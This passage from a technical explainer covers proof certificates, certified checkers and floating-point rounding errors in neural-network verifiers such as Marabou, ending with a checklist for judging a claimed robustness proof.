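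A certificate grows with the search tree, because a tree with k splits has k + 1 leaves and each leaf needs its own multipliers. Proving z ≤ 2.5 for the three-node graph's cut network took six cases, so that certificate has six leaves. In the worst case the number of leaves is exponential, and for the complexity reasons given earlier, no other kind of certificate is likely to stay short for every query.

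Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 queries about the aircraft networks, of which Marabou answered 113 with UNSAT:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| leaves in all certificates | more than 1.46 million (about 13,000 per query) |
| leaves that failed the check | 77 |
| queries in which every leaf passed | 97 of 113 |
| extra solving time | 5.7% on average |
| checking time compared with solving time | 66.5% shorter on average |

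Isac and colleagues gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic. It found each one UNSAT in less than 20 seconds, so the flaws were in the certificates and not in Marabou's answers. This suggests using a fast solver for the search and a slow, precise one for the few leaves that fail. The 5.7% figure is somewhat optimistic, however, because they had switched off many of Marabou's techniques for tightening bounds, which the method did not yet support.

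Certificate size remained a problem, mainly because the solver saved lemmas as soon as it learned them, whether or not the proof would need them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes the unnecessary lemmas by working backwards from each contradiction. The sign of a variable's coefficient shows whether the contradiction uses that variable's upper or lower bound. If a lemma supplied that bound, the algorithm keeps the lemma and examines its proof in the same way. The best version also looks for a minimal set of lemmas for each step. It reduced certificate size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the solver's running time.

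### Checkers and exact fractions

A checker is also a program and may contain bugs. Marabou's first checker was written in C++. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) moved it to Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and replaced floating-point arithmetic with exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) added a formal proof of the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. Users of such a checker don't have to trust Marabou's search, only the much smaller system that the checker depends on.

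In December 2025, Gokavarapu proposed a certificate format that is not tied to one solver. All constraints and multipliers are written with fractions. A checker rejects a leaf if any multiplier is negative, if the variables don't cancel exactly, or if the remaining inequality is true. A second kind of certificate proves a bound instead of a contradiction. For example, the last four constraints in the active leaf above prove z ≤ 0.5.

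Gokavarapu also shows that a leaf with d variables never needs more than d + 1 non-zero multipliers. The active leaf reaches this limit, with four variables and five multipliers. The aircraft encoding has 610 variables, so its limit is 611 per leaf. The result does not limit the number of leaves.

The companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), describes how to combine leaf certificates into one proof for the whole query. It uses the split rule above but also allows splits of the input range. It only outlines planned experiments, so how large the fractions become on real networks remains an open question.

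Requiring exact cancellation can also make the check reject a valid contradiction when the solver rounds its multipliers. Suppose rounding changes the third multiplier in the active leaf from 1 to 0.999. The sum is then 0.001·(f1 − x) ≥ 0.1. The variables no longer cancel, so the strict check rejects the leaf. But f1 is at most 1 and x is at least 0, so the left side is at most 0.001 and the contradiction still holds. Marabou's form of the lemma handles this case because it uses the bounds on the remaining variables.

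Few verifiers produce certificates. Verifiers built on bound propagation compute multipliers, such as the β in β-CROWN, so they could in principle export them for an exact check.

### Rounding inside the solver

Most solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit format, float32, keeps about seven decimal digits, and the 64-bit format, float64, keeps about sixteen. Each operation rounds its result, and the rounding errors can accumulate over a long run of the simplex method.

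Reluplex used float64 and checked for numerical error every 5,000 pivots. It put the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, recalculated the basic variables, and added up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the tableau from the original one with a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

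These safeguards catch gradual drift, but they don't guarantee a correct answer. The solver may return UNSAT between two measurements. Rebuilding the tableau corrects its coefficients, but not a wrong bound that the solver has already derived from them. The rebuilt tableau still contains rounding errors, though fewer. Even an error far below 10⁻⁶ can cause a wrong answer. The query z ≥ 0.5 on the running network has exactly one solution, at x = 0.5. If rounding turns the upper bound on z into 0.49999999, the solver discards that solution and returns UNSAT.

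*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) cites observations that Reluplex and MIPVerify, the MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, have both occasionally given wrong answers on large benchmarks.

### Rounding in the deployed network

An exactly checked certificate removes the doubt about the solver's arithmetic, but it still describes a network that computes without rounding. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can make (a + b) + c differ from a + (b + c), so the network's output depends on the order of operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that, for this reason, fast methods for computing convolutions give slightly different outputs, and that ONNX files don't contain enough detail to determine which output a system will produce.

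In the running example, the computed z has no rounding error if x is a float32 number. But suppose two further layers add 10,000,001 to z and then subtract it. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, so the proof of z ≤ 0.6 still holds. Float32, however, has no number between 10,000,001 and 10,000,002. At x = 0.5, the sum is exactly halfway between them, and the standard rule rounds it to the even one, 10,000,002. Subtracting 10,000,001 then gives z = 1, which violates the property.

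Jia and Rinard looked for such failures in networks that had been trained normally for robustness. They chose images for which MIPVerify's claim of robustness was only just true, and computed the same convolutions in five ways in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a permitted change that altered the label although the verifier had ruled this out. Depending on the method of computation, there were between 8 and 32 failures out of 64.

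CROWN's loose bounds gave some protection against false proofs. It could prove robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images, but for none of the borderline versions. But Jia and Rinard made CROWN give false proofs too, using a specially constructed network.

The risk is greater when an attacker supplies the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes how Szász and colleagues (2025) hid unwanted behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments, such as those that sum numbers in a particular order. A verifier that models the network using real numbers can't detect this behaviour, because it doesn't exist in that model.

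Murray's experiments examined both the ordinary risk and the malicious one. They used a simpler method than exact verification. This method proves robustness if the winning score's lead is greater than L·ε, where ε is the permitted change to the input and L is a limit on how fast the lead can change. For three normally trained float32 networks, Murray found false proofs only for changes of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack found none among the test images. After Murray added large constants that cancel in real arithmetic, the digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of 9,549 proofs for ordinary test images were false. For a network that classifies colour photographs, 7.9% of the proofs were false. These are minimum figures because the attack may have missed other false proofs.

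### Ways to account for rounding

Jia and Rinard argue that a safety margin, such as verifying robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, does not guarantee a correct answer, because nothing in the method limits the rounding error to the chosen margin. In the example with 10,000,001, the property held with 0.1 to spare, but rounding changed the output by 0.5.

A MILP solver that computes with exact fractions would avoid rounding errors. But the big-M bounds would also have to be calculated exactly, and the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard found no deep learning library that uses exact arithmetic.

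*Directed rounding* is more practical. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always stays between them. This makes the bounds valid for the real-number network. To cover the deployed network, the verifier must also widen the bounds to allow for that network's own rounding errors, which depend on how the software computes each layer.

Murray instead bounds the total effect of rounding in the network by a number D, which has to hold for every permitted input, and requires a correspondingly larger lead:

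```
real arithmetic:     lead > L·ε
floating point:      lead > L·ε + D
```

The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it does not. In float64, the extra term did not reduce the provable accuracy of any tested network. In float32, the best version kept at least 98.3% of the accuracy it could prove in real arithmetic on four of five image classifiers, and 76.6% on the fifth. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, kept 99.6% on one network but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four, and even these figures leave out part of ERAN's own rounding error.

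Quantised networks avoid the problem by restricting values to multiples of a fixed step. For example, if all weights and activations are multiples of 1/16, every product is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the accumulated error stays below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact result. The quantisation has to be planned before training.

One can also verify the program that runs the network instead of the mathematical function. Manino and colleagues do this for networks written in C, but Murray notes that their largest benchmark network has 170,000 parameters and that existing program verifiers solve few of the instances.

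Most of the leading tools in the competition do none of this. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. PyRAT rounds its intervals outwards to account for rounding errors in its own calculations.

### A checklist for a claimed proof

1. Does the encoding match the network? A certificate shows only that the constraints at the root of its tree have no solution, so the checker should rebuild those constraints from the network and property files. In the 2022 experiments by Isac and colleagues, Marabou simplified each query before it began recording the proof, and the certificates did not cover that step.

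2. Where do the bounds come from? A certificate that takes an invalid bound as given can pass every check and still "prove" a false property. Each bound needs its own derivation from the input range, or from the negated property.

3. Which arithmetic do the solver, the checker and the deployed network use? For a network from a trusted source, one can compare the proof's margin with a realistic rounding error. The property z ≤ 0.6 holds with 0.1 to spare, while z ≤ 0.5 has no margin at all. If the network comes from someone who might want to cheat, only a method that bounds the rounding error will do.

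4. Is there a certificate, and did every leaf pass? A failed leaf leaves part of the input range unproved until another solver settles it. If there is no certificate, a second solver that works differently and a serious search for violations are the best substitutes. Agreement between two solvers is useful evidence, but they may share a mistake, especially if both read the same faulty query.

5. Is it the right property? Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between a statement about a network's input and output numbers and a statement about the things those numbers represent. They divide the argument into separate proofs: one for the network, one that carries the result over to real quantities such as distances and speeds, and one for the whole program around the network. A verifier supplies only the first. For the aircraft networks, it can prove that the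 advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Whether the aircraft then avoid each other also depends on the sensors, on how the aircraft respond, and on the advice that follows a moment later.
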